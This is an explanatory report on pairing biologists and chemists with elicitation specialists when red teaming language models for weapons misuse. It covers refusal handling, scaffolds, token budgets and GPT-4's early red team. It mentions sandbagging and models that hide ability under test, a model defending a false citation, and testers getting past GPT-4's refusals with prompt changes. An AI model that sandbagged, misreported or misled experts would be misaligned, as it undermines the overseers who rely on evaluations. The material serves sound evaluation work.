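# Pairing domain scientists with machine-learning elicitation specialists in biological and chemical misuse red teaming

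## What does each side of a paired red team contribute?

Misuse red teaming means probing an AI system as an adversary would, to learn whether someone could use it to cause harm. Here, testers check whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, could help a person plan, make or use a biological or chemical weapon. The companies that build the models, government institutes and specialist nonprofits all run these tests.

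The results matter because developers have said they will apply stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability, called a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines its "High" threshold as the point at which a model could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training in creating biological or chemical threats. This definition relies on the idea of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. When a model fails the tests, its developer may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability, a conclusion known as a rule-out. But models can also fail tests for reasons unrelated to ability.

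Few people have both of the skills needed to test a model well for biological and chemical misuse. A domain scientist (a biologist, chemist or biosecurity expert) can judge whether an answer is correct, useful and dangerous. An elicitation specialist is a machine-learning practitioner skilled in drawing out a model's full ability. In a paired red team, the two work together on the same tasks.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

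People use "red teaming" to mean two kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. A safeguard test measures whether those safeguards stop a determined user. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, recommends that capability evaluators get the best performance they can out of the model, and that safeguard red teams try to reach a fixed goal in realistic conditions, with at least as much information as an attacker would have. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only safeguard tests. It asks developers to start by stating what their safeguards must prevent and, preferably, which threat actors they have in mind.

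In a safeguard test, a refusal shows that the protection worked, but in a capability test it is closer to missing data because it leaves the model's ability unmeasured. METR (2024), an independent evaluation group, lists ethical refusals among "spurious" failures, which a little extra training would probably remove. Its guidelines have evaluators fix the cause and rerun the task, patch over the failure, or count the run as a success.

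The source of a refusal also matters. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of biosecurity tasks for AI agents, separates requests that the provider's safety filter blocked from requests that the model itself declined. The filter stopped GPT-5.5 on 40% of routine tasks, while the model declined only 4% after reasoning about them. Neither figure measures biological knowledge. A developer can also change the refusal rate without changing the model's weights. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, so that the company can make refusals stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

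Anthropic gave an example of using both tests in July 2026, for influence campaigns rather than biology. It ran the capability test on a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse, and found Claude Opus 5 well short of being able to run an autonomous operation. The fully trained version refused. If Anthropic had tested only that version, the refusals would have left it unclear whether the model could run such an operation.

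Evaluators without a helpful-only model have to correct for refusals afterwards, which is tricky. If a model refuses 35% of the questions and answers 60% of the rest correctly, it scores 39% when refusals count as zero and 60% when they are dropped. SecureBio, a nonprofit biosecurity group that tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, published both kinds of score for one set of biology tasks. On its test of knowledge about especially dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 after SecureBio corrected for refusals. But Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the questions, so its corrected score rests on less than a tenth of the test, and there is no particular reason to think that tenth was typical.

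### The levels of elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task, through prompting, repeated attempts, tools, scaffolds or further training. Under-elicitation is testing that reveals only part of that ability, and the elicitation gap is the part it misses. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", with methods that often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

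The techniques run roughly from what any user can do in a chat window to what only a developer, or someone with deep access to the model, can do:

1. Clearer prompts. The tester removes ambiguity, supplies missing context, or asks the model to break the task into parts.
2. Worked examples. The tester puts a few solved problems of the same type into the prompt, a method known as few-shot prompting. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a study of models that hide their ability, uses five.
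3. Repeated attempts. The tester asks for many answers and keeps the best. In biology this already assumes that somebody can recognise the best one.
4. Tools and scaffolds. A scaffold, also called a harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The tools may include web search, a programming environment or the software that working biologists use. Some scaffolds set several copies of the model to criticise each other's work.
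5. A helpful-only model. Usually only the developer can supply one. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes an early case, in which the company gave expert participants a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky biological questions directly. It also gave participants time to get used to the models and facilitators to put questions to.
6. Fine-tuning. The tester trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes the model itself. For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained models to reveal an ability only when given a password and then tried to recover it without the password. Fine-tuning worked best.

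That last result comes from models built to hide something, so it is only indirect evidence about an ordinary model in an ordinary biology test. The list also orders the levels more by the access and effort they require than by their results, and testers usually combine several. According to UK AISI, the combined gains can be comparable to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

How far up the list evaluators should go depends on the question they are trying to answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union, notes that evaluators don't always want to find the upper limit of a model's ability. In misuse testing they mostly do, because they can't rule out a capability without making a claim about that limit.

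### The scientist's work

A red team has to decide what to ask a model before writing any prompts. NIST recommends starting from a threat profile that describes who the malicious actor is, what they are trying to do, how a model would help and how harm would follow. A biologist who has done the laboratory work knows which steps toward causing harm people tend to fail at and which ones anyone can look up. The real task is often too dangerous to test, so evaluators replace it with a harmless one that calls for the same abilities. Judging whether the substitute is as hard as the original takes scientific expertise, and if that judgement is wrong, the score means little no matter how good the prompting is.

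The scientist then reads the answers. Three SecureBio experts with doctorates and a combined 36 years of hands-on laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the GPT-5.5 versions. They found the scientific reasoning strong, but they also caught the model citing a paper that did not support its claims. It kept defending the false conclusion until an expert pointed out the error. To a reader without their background, that answer would have looked as good as the others. Expertise also revealed strengths. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those of a real but unpublished follow-up study, a match that only someone who knew the study could have noticed.

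A long, accurate answer may still provide no uplift if it adds nothing to a textbook, while a brief remark about why a method keeps failing may save someone months. NIST's guidance concerns only the risk that a model adds, and OpenAI designed its GPT-4 study on the same principle, measuring risk as improvement over existing resources. Judging uplift requires someone who knows what the literature already contains and how much of it a given user could put into practice. SecureBio's experts, for example, concluded that GPT-5.5 probably limited its help to novices by withholding practical detail, but that its high-level direction might still assist people with experience.

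OpenAI's job notice *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* describes a role that involves shaping the questions, scenarios and success criteria, and reviewing findings for severity, novelty and impact. OpenAI asks for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but lists experience with AI safety evaluations or model red teaming under "nice to have".

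### The specialist's work

An elicitation specialist asks why a model gave a poor answer. Some refusals are obvious, but many are not. METR's catalogue of spurious failures includes false claims that a tool is unavailable, partly finished tasks with a suggestion that somebody else complete them, and software bugs that cut off the instructions before the model receives them. A biologist reading the output could mistake any of these for a lack of knowledge.

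In SecureBio's test, the model sometimes refused a request and still partly fulfilled it. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter, but the model refused, wholly or partly, in 23% of attempts at one DNA-design task. Even then, it typically submitted a partly correct answer. In a separate planning task, every run contained a statement of refusal, but many went on to offer an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original request. Someone who stopped reading at the refusal would have missed this, as would an automatic grader that gave a zero to any response containing a refusal phrase.

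A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for this. The company randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, including some from a helpful-only version of the model, and had another model grade each for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness.

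Building the scaffold is more ordinary engineering, but it can decide the result. METR's minimum scaffold lets the model reason step by step, run commands and see their output, and keep track of a task too long for its context window. When SecureBio read its transcripts, it found strong biological reasoning alongside simple mistakes in using the tools, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. A mistake like that can lower the model's biology score, but a programmer can recognize it as a coding error and often fix it in minutes.

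Deciding when to stop is harder. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on capability. If so, more effort cannot settle the question, and someone has to judge when the effort is sufficient. METR proposes that evaluators work on a set of practice tasks, fixing every spurious failure, until they have either dealt with all the major remaining kinds of failure or dealt with the top five and found that new kinds still appear. They then use new tasks to measure the final score. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better.

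METR calls all this informed guesswork, and it was writing about general autonomous abilities rather than biology, but separating practice from scoring has since become standard advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and keeping the other 20–30% untouched for the final result. It counts tuning on the scored questions among the most common and consequential mistakes. Doing so can make a model look better than it is, so the specialist also has to guard against overstatement. Outsiders can seldom check how well any of this was done. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that every developer's report it examined was weak on listing the conditions of elicitation.

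### Why OpenAI pairs them

In its 18 June 2025 announcement on preparing for models at the High threshold, OpenAI wrote that most expert red teamers lack expertise in biological risk and may be unable to judge how harmful an output is, while most biology experts have little experience exploiting a model's vulnerabilities. The company was using both groups to test different aspects of its system and "pairing them up in teams for the most sophisticated red teaming."

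OpenAI published no figures behind either "most", so this is a practitioner's observation, not a finding. It has some independent support from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-society group that had urged the US government nine months earlier to recommend subject-matter experts for red teams. CDT also wanted developers to teach red teams common ways of getting around safeguards, which addresses the same shortage by training people instead of pairing them.

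The OpenAI statement concerns safeguard tests, in which people try to defeat all of the company's protections together, as a determined and well-resourced adversary might. OpenAI describes its capability assessments separately, as "informed by expert input", and does not mention pairs there. Getting past a filter also takes somewhat different skills from getting the best work out of a model that already complies, and a helpful-only model may have hardly any safeguards to get past.

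Capability tests also need both kinds of skill, because interpreting a failed answer means judging whether the answer is really wrong and whether the model would have got it right with better elicitation. METR's categories of failure divide along much the same line. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to detect and correct a "spurious" failure. "Real" failures include a poor grasp of a technical topic, which generally only someone who understands the topic will notice.

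A biologist working alone may correctly see that an answer is wrong but underestimate the model by blaming its knowledge, when the prompt was muddled or the biologist tried only once and ten attempts would have produced a good answer. An elicitation specialist working alone can get fuller and more confident answers without knowing whether they would work in a laboratory, and so can either overestimate or underestimate the model.

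UK AISI points out that malicious actors differ in the same two ways, in their ability to apply elicitation techniques and in the domain expertise they need to write good prompts and assess the model's responses. NIST asks evaluators to account for any gap between the effort they put in and the effort a threat actor could. A team with only one of the two skills would struggle to estimate that gap for an adversary who had both.

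## How does weak elicitation make a model look less capable than it is?

When a model fails a biology task, the score doesn't show whether the model lacked the ability or the test kept it from showing that ability. UK AISI notes in *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would get the model to solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would help. Somebody has to read the transcript, the full record of the prompts and the model's reasoning, tool use and answers.

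### Refusals, single questions and missing context

The simplest case is a refusal that a grader records as inability. A provider's filter replaces the answer with a fixed message or status code, while a refusal by the model itself sits inside an otherwise complete response and takes some reading to find. Across the 16 combinations of model and scaffold in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, refusal rates on legitimate tasks, all drawn from published research, ran from 7% to 74%. About a tenth of the benchmark's 5,136 runs produced no usable output, and marking those as wrong answers would have capped the score at roughly 90%.

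Correcting for refusals is mostly the elicitation specialist's job, but the biologist helps with borderline answers, where a vague paragraph could be a soft refusal or the best answer the model can give.

A single question can also fail where a conversation would have worked. A scientist advising a colleague would first ask what equipment the lab has and what the colleague has already tried. A model given only one question has to answer without those details, so it gives a generic answer or a good answer to a slightly different question. AISI treats written questions, with answers of 100 to 400 words, as its broadest and fastest kind of test, but for a full assessment it would always add longer tasks, randomised trials or both. Correcting this problem falls mostly to the domain scientist, because a useful follow-up question depends on recognising what the first answer lacked.

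Missing context can make a model look less capable than it is. The model may state an assumption and carry on from it, or follow a sensible reading of the instructions and lose marks because the examiner had another reading in mind. Experts often leave out what everybody in their field knows, so the biologist who wrote the task may not notice the gap. An outsider who follows the instructions literally will often find it sooner, and the biologist can then supply the missing fact.

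Sometimes the context is in the prompt but never reaches the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with different limits on input length, or in a compressed form that performs worse. It suggests trying a few questions first and investigating if the results differ much from the developer's published scores. It also says that scoring should be the same for every model, but that prompting can differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. A prompt that suits a model badly gives little information about that model's ability, even if every other model received the same prompt.

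### Tools and files

A model cannot do some tasks in a plain chat window. Most tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal come with data files, such as a DNA sequence or a protein structure, that the model has to analyse. Without the file, even a capable model can only plan the analysis, so the transcript contains no result. A biologist knows which databases and programs a working scientist would use for the job, and a programmer can connect them to the model and notice when the model calls them incorrectly.

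*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that need both biology and software skills, including writing code for laboratory robots and designing DNA fragments for assembly. Every agent beat the median expert on all three, though the agents were weaker on a task that required new bioinformatics reasoning than on work with published protocols. A written quiz would probably have missed much of this ability.

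*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) contains a more direct comparison for biology and chemistry. It used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Biomni-R0, a standalone model, answered 74.6% correctly, and Biomni-A1, an agent from the same family, answered 78.5%. The agent correctly answered nearly half of the questions that the standalone model missed, or about 12% of the whole set, so it must also have missed about 8% that the standalone model got right. Some of these differences are probably due to guessing, as in any multiple-choice test. Even so, someone who always picked the better of the two answers would have scored about 87%.

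Good elicitation does not always require more elaborate software. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) found that frontier agents completed standard bioinformatics workflows at high rates without heavy scaffolding. Their individual steps were still fragile because they chose files on superficial grounds, did little to check their inputs and were easily distracted by irrelevant material.

### One attempt or many

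Language models often give different answers to the same question. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2, a tester who asks only once will see a failure four times out of five, while a tester who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing at least one success. A reviewer can spot this problem in the transcripts when there is only one run per question, or when there are several runs and their answers disagree.

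The whole gain from repeated attempts depends on the scientist's ability to recognize a right answer. The elicitation specialist can easily produce the five answers, but the 67% is only the chance that at least one of them is right. Someone who cannot tell which answers are right and picks at random still has a 20% chance of choosing a right one, the same as if they had asked once. A scientist who finds a right answer 80% of the time when there is one has a 54% chance.

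Real attempts are also correlated, because a model that has misunderstood a mechanism will often misunderstand it again on the next try. Suppose a model averages 20% on a set of questions. If it always answers the same fifth correctly and never gets the rest, five attempts still yield 20%. If it has a 40% chance on each question in one half of the set and no chance on the other half, five attempts yield 46%. Applying the formula to the average success rate therefore gives an upper bound, and evaluators have to run the attempts to see how far below it the model falls. Varying the approach between attempts, instead of repeating the prompt, should reduce the correlation.

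*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in six frontier models, using 100 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many disciplines. One long attempt succeeded 42% of the time. When the same computing budget was divided among ten shorter attempts, at least one succeeded 61% of the time. If the short attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded about 90% of the time, even if each was only half as likely to succeed as the long one.

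The same study suggests how much a knowledgeable judge can help. Each model could answer the same question repeatedly, and in one condition it was told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised success by 25.2 percentage points with that feedback and by 9.3 points without it. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by elimination. Feedback made a clear difference on only one of the other four tests.

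No real user has a perfect marker. McFadyen and colleagues consider this kind of feedback less realistic for open-ended expert questions than for code, which a computer can check. A scientist on a red team provides an imperfect version of this feedback.

In both conditions, the researchers gave credit if any of a model's submissions was right. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. A biologist reading such a transcript could pick out the better answer. A small pilot suggested that another language model could do much of this selection on some tests, so the work would depend less on the scientist's time.

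### Token budgets

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model can process during a task. If the limit is too low, the transcript breaks off in the middle of sensible work or ends in a hurried answer. The elicitation specialist can raise the limit, but it may take a scientist to judge whether the unfinished work was promising.

Recording why each run ended helps show whether a larger token budget might have improved the result. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, about a third of McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback used up their budget of 10 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 2% used up their 5 million, and the rest ended because the model kept repeating the same answer. A still larger budget might have rescued some of the runs that ran out of tokens, but probably few of those that ended in repetition.

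The strongest evidence on token budgets comes from cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported work with the company Irregular in which models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so most of the expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

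AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that tasks that would take a skilled person longer also require more tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

This may not hold in biology. HealthBench scores rose by only 0.3 points between 16,000 and 10 million tokens, and in BioVeil MATRIX the longest runs were not the most accurate. AISI finds that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Biology includes both kinds of work, since a sequence-analysis program returns a result quickly but a failure in a laboratory procedure may not be apparent for weeks. In laboratory work, a scientist's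 comment might help more than another million tokens, though none of these studies tested that.

Irregular proposes choosing the token budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

### Early errors in long tasks

A model can be fairly good at every part of a long task and still rarely finish it. If a task has five steps and each succeeds 70% of the time, the whole task succeeds 0.7^5, or 17%, of the time. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 59% of the time. Fixing small problems with files or formatting can therefore more than triple the success rate without any change in the model's grasp of biology. Refusals compound in the same way. A filter that blocked one step in ten at random would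 stop a model with perfect knowledge in 41% of five-step tasks.

This arithmetic also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, but they are usually correlated in a way that raises the chance of finishing a run. Suppose half of all runs start well and succeed at each step 95% of the time, while the other half start badly and succeed only 45% of the time. The average per step is still 70%, but about 40% of runs finish instead of 17%. Agents can also go back and repair mistakes, which the calculation leaves out. Multiplying the average success rates of the steps can therefore make a model look less capable than it is.

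An early error may appear in a transcript as pages of competent work on the wrong material, or as repeated attempts at one obstacle until the budget runs out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated cyberattack focused on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in sections involving ordinary IT.

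A paired team can deal with this by having the scientist write a correct intermediate result, which the specialist gives to the model before restarting the run from that point. The team should report the assisted score separately, since an adversary might not have the same help.

### How much elicitation adds

UK AISI has tried to make elicitation experiments more systematic. Under its checklist, researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They then fix egregious failures, work through the prompting techniques that might help, and report what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it. Without a baseline, nobody can tell how much of a score came from the team's effort.

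The study by McFadyen and colleagues follows this pattern and uses the same simple scaffold throughout. The table shows the average gain from each of three changes. The gains overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

| Test | Larger token budget | Repeated submissions | Ten short attempts instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 | +17.3 | +18.9 |
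| HealthBench (medicine) | +0.3 | +14.2 | +28.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | +11.7 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | +0.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |

*Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench's token-budget gain, which is on that test's own scale. The first column starts from the upper end of the budgets that published tests typically use.*

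None of the five tests measures biological misuse. The closest are probably Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, which depend on expert knowledge and were run without tools. On both, extra attempts helped more than extra tokens, though this advantage was smaller for newer models on all five tests.

The idea that inexpensive changes can improve a model as much as a much larger training run goes back at least to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper measures each improvement by its "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match the improvement without the technique. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so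 the gain was at least 20.

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20, similar to the five- to twentyfold range UK AISI now quotes. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Running the improved model cost anywhere from the same as before to 100 times as much. One of the larger gains, over 26 on a mathematics test, came from generating 100 solutions and having a trained checker choose the best.

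Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains were often specific to one kind of task, and the models were from 2023 or earlier. Current models are already trained to reason step by step and use tools, so the survey doesn't justify multiplying their abilities by 20. Its suggestion that developers leave a safety buffer is less dated. Because others may find improvements after a model's release, developers could apply protections at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous.

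### Which risk the effort can bound

All of these corrections help estimate the most that a person could get out of a model. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, calls this human-bounding elicitation. The red team stands in for the adversary, and if it is at least as capable, its best result is an upper limit on what the adversary could achieve. Checking whether the team is capable enough means comparing its labour and skills with the adversary's. Redwood Research's example is 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent, but could not represent everyone who might work on an openly released model for years. A developer that keeps control of its model can rerun the tests as techniques improve.

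In biology, a comparison of red teamers with attackers has to cover both scientific and elicitation skill, because one attacker with laboratory training might get more from a model than a hundred contractors who can't judge its answers.

Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the risk that something in real use might trigger dangerous performance that never appeared in testing, for instance because the model had withheld its ability. A red team more skilled than every plausible attacker doesn't rule this out, because the model might behave differently only when it is under test. The developer instead needs a stand-in built to be at least as dangerous as the real model could be in use. One way to build it is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the dangerous task itself.

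Redwood Research points out that such training can fail if graders can't tell a deliberately weak answer from the model's best one. In biology, those graders would have to be domain scientists.

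## Have experts new to language models understated them?

Some experts new to language models have probably understated what the models can do, but the direct evidence is thin, and most of it concerns GPT-4. The evidence from that model's testing in 2022 and 2023 consists of one sentence in an OpenAI document, one participant's memories and a few press interviews. OpenAI ran a larger study in 2024, but it addressed a different question. A convincing test would start with a task on which an expert new to language models got a poor result. Someone better at elicitation would repeat the task on the same model, and a qualified judge would compare the answers without knowing who had obtained which. Nobody did this with the GPT-4 experts' tasks.

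### The GPT-4 red team

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, puts their number at more than 50. OpenAI chose them for their research or professional experience in fields that included chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, law, education and economics. A few of the fields, such as alignment research, involve AI itself.

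In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it left the base model out of its comparisons because domain experts had found it hard to use effectively. A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Experienced users get around this by writing the start of a document that the answer would naturally complete, a technique that virologists don't learn in the laboratory.

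The footnote is good evidence that knowing a field isn't enough to use a model in an unfamiliar form. But it is weak evidence that the experts misjudged GPT-4, because OpenAI's analysis relied on versions trained to follow instructions, which are much easier to use. OpenAI also gives no figures and doesn't say whether machine-learning specialists found the base model any easier.

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI was more careful about elicitation when it discussed autonomy than when it discussed weapons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. ARC found the model ineffective, but OpenAI warned that a reliable judgment would require ARC to do its own fine-tuning and test the final version. In the section on weapons, OpenAI reported that testers got vague, impractical or wrong answers, especially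 when they asked for long sets of instructions. It mentioned that browsing and other tools might help a malicious user, but it didn't warn that better prompting or fine-tuning might have removed some of the failures. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the failures came from GPT-4 and how many from the way testers used it.

The weapons testers still found some uplift from GPT-4, even if they had little practice with language models. They put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate.

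### Nathan Labenz's account

Nathan Labenz studied chemistry and later co-founded a company that makes video ads with AI. He got early access to GPT-4 as a customer, then asked to join the red team. He described this on his own podcast in November 2023, and 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, included the recording in an episode of its podcast the following month.

Labenz looked up his fellow participants and found that some were accomplished, but most showed little understanding of how to use language models. Engagement was low, few people tried advanced techniques, and OpenAI provided little coaching. This mattered because, in 2022, getting a model's best performance usually took careful prompting. One participant reported "No improvement over GPT-3", the previous generation. Labenz was certain such reports were mistaken, and he replied to them with prompts that, he says, produced much better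 results.

Those replies are the closest anyone came to repeating an expert's task with better elicitation. But Labenz doesn't give the tasks, prompts or answers, or say whether the person who saw no improvement worked in biology, chemistry or another field. He also seems to have judged the new answers himself. If he didn't know the subject, he could have mistaken a fuller answer for a more accurate one, and OpenAI noted that GPT-4's wrong answers about weapons often looked persuasive. The original report of no improvement may also have been right for that task. In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was not vastly better than earlier models.

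Benchmarks could have settled some of this, but OpenAI told the red team not to run any. Labenz partly got around the rule by working through individual benchmark questions by hand and comparing his results with published ones. A participant who followed the rule had little besides personal impressions for judging the model.

Labenz also saw only part of what the others were doing. He was there for two months, and for a while he wrote about half of the posts in the team's shared channel. Someone who posted little may have been idle or working well without reporting it there.

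The other testers also had much less time than Labenz. Murgia (2023) reports in *OpenAI's red team* that the testing lasted six months and that the experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on it. Her *Financial Times* article is based on interviews with more than a dozen members of the team. Labenz gave up all his other work for two months, which comes to about 350 hours even at 40 hours a week, so Murgia's range can't include him, although she interviewed him. An expert with ten hours may understate a model's capabilities for lack of time, whatever their skill.

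Murgia lists 14 of the people she interviewed. Several were AI researchers, including Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and José Hernández-Orallo, who works on AI evaluation. Labenz's description therefore can't have applied to everyone. Only one of the 14 is listed as a chemist or biologist, and he was a skilled user of language models.

OpenAI removed Labenz from the programme after he took his safety concerns to a board member, which may have biased his memory of how the company ran it. But he doesn't sound resentful. He went on to praise much of OpenAI's later safety work, and he said that he had probably seen only an early "slice in time", before OpenAI's own staff had used the model very much.

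Scientists may not have been the only people short of practice. Labenz also says that when OpenAI gave the team a version meant to refuse dangerous requests, he got past the refusals with a very simple change to the prompt. A member of OpenAI's staff replied that they couldn't reproduce the result. If his account is accurate, some of the under-elicitation he saw happened because GPT-4 was new and hardly anyone had learned to use it, not because the testers had scientific backgrounds.

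Labenz's account is a credible first-hand report that under-elicitation happened, but it can't show how common the problem was among biologists and chemists, or whether it changed any of OpenAI's conclusions about weapons.

### A calm tester and a worried one

Two weeks after GPT-4's release, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* asked weapons researchers about it. In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, Gaulkin (2023) identifies only one of the people he quotes as a tester. That tester, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, studies how AI affects the risk of unintended conflict. She spent about ten hours with GPT-4 and said, "I didn't think it was that scary." Refusals probably don't explain her verdict, because she mostly used a version without the safety training.

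The article doesn't establish that Kahn got too little out of the model, because it reports neither her prompts nor how experienced she was with language models. She had looked at disinformation, hacking and the corruption of military data, so her verdict is little evidence about biology or chemistry. John Burden, who researches how to evaluate AI systems, was also fairly calm about GPT-4, so a person could evidently know a good deal about testing AI and still not find the model very alarming. He doubted that research was the main obstacle to acquiring a weapon, although he worried that the model could cut the time it took.

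Kahn also sounded different in the *Financial Times* two weeks later, when she told Murgia that she hadn't expected such a detailed how-to when she asked about a cyberattack on military systems. The two remarks are compatible, because an answer can be surprisingly detailed without being dangerous. But read separately, the articles give different impressions of what she found, which is a good reason not to treat either quotation as a measurement.

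Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, reached a more worrying view. He connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. He told Murgia that, with these resources, the model suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found somewhere to have it made. He saw "significant risk" of people doing dangerous chemistry. White knew machine learning as well as chemistry, so he had much of the expertise that a paired team is meant to combine. His research group uses machine learning to design materials, and according to the University of Rochester, he had been working with early versions of GPT-4 since September 2022.

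The system card describes a very similar test by an unnamed red teamer, who started from a harmless cancer drug and used GPT-4 with several chemistry tools to find alternative compounds. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. Someone who read only the second result would think GPT-4 less useful to a chemist than the first result suggests.

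The tester's skill may not explain the difference, because the tasks were not the same. Finding variants of a known compound is usually easier than designing something new. The tester also had specialised software that proposed the variants, and a computational chemist could have run that software without GPT-4. The same tester would have to try the task without GPT-4 to show what the model added. A chemist with no practice using language models would have to try it with the same tools to show what that practice added. Neither comparison appears in the card or in Murgia's article.

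White's view could also be too pessimistic. Murgia reports no laboratory test of the compound White was offered, and a plausible suggestion is far from being a weapon. White and Kahn also don't necessarily disagree. Kahn limited her reassurance to GPT-4 "as it stands by itself" and told Gaulkin that connecting the model to other systems could make a difference. The safest conclusion from the two accounts is that tools greatly affected what a tester could see. Connecting the model to tools took a skill that many domain scientists lacked in 2022, so White's test supports pairing, but only indirectly.

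### OpenAI's study of 100 people

In January 2024, OpenAI published a much more systematic study. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. Each person worked alone on five written tasks covering different stages of creating a biological threat. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, set the tasks and graded the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

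People with GPT-4 scored somewhat higher in both groups, as the table shows.

| | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Gain in completeness with GPT-4 | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that did not refuse | Standard version |
| Daily users of language models | Very few | About half |

The biologists gained more than the students despite having less practice, but any of several other differences between the groups could have hidden a disadvantage from inexperience. The biologists knew much more biology and had a more cooperative model. OpenAI saw students with the standard version spend time trying to get around its safeguards. A simple text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists'. The biologists also asked more detailed questions, judging by a small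 sample of responses.

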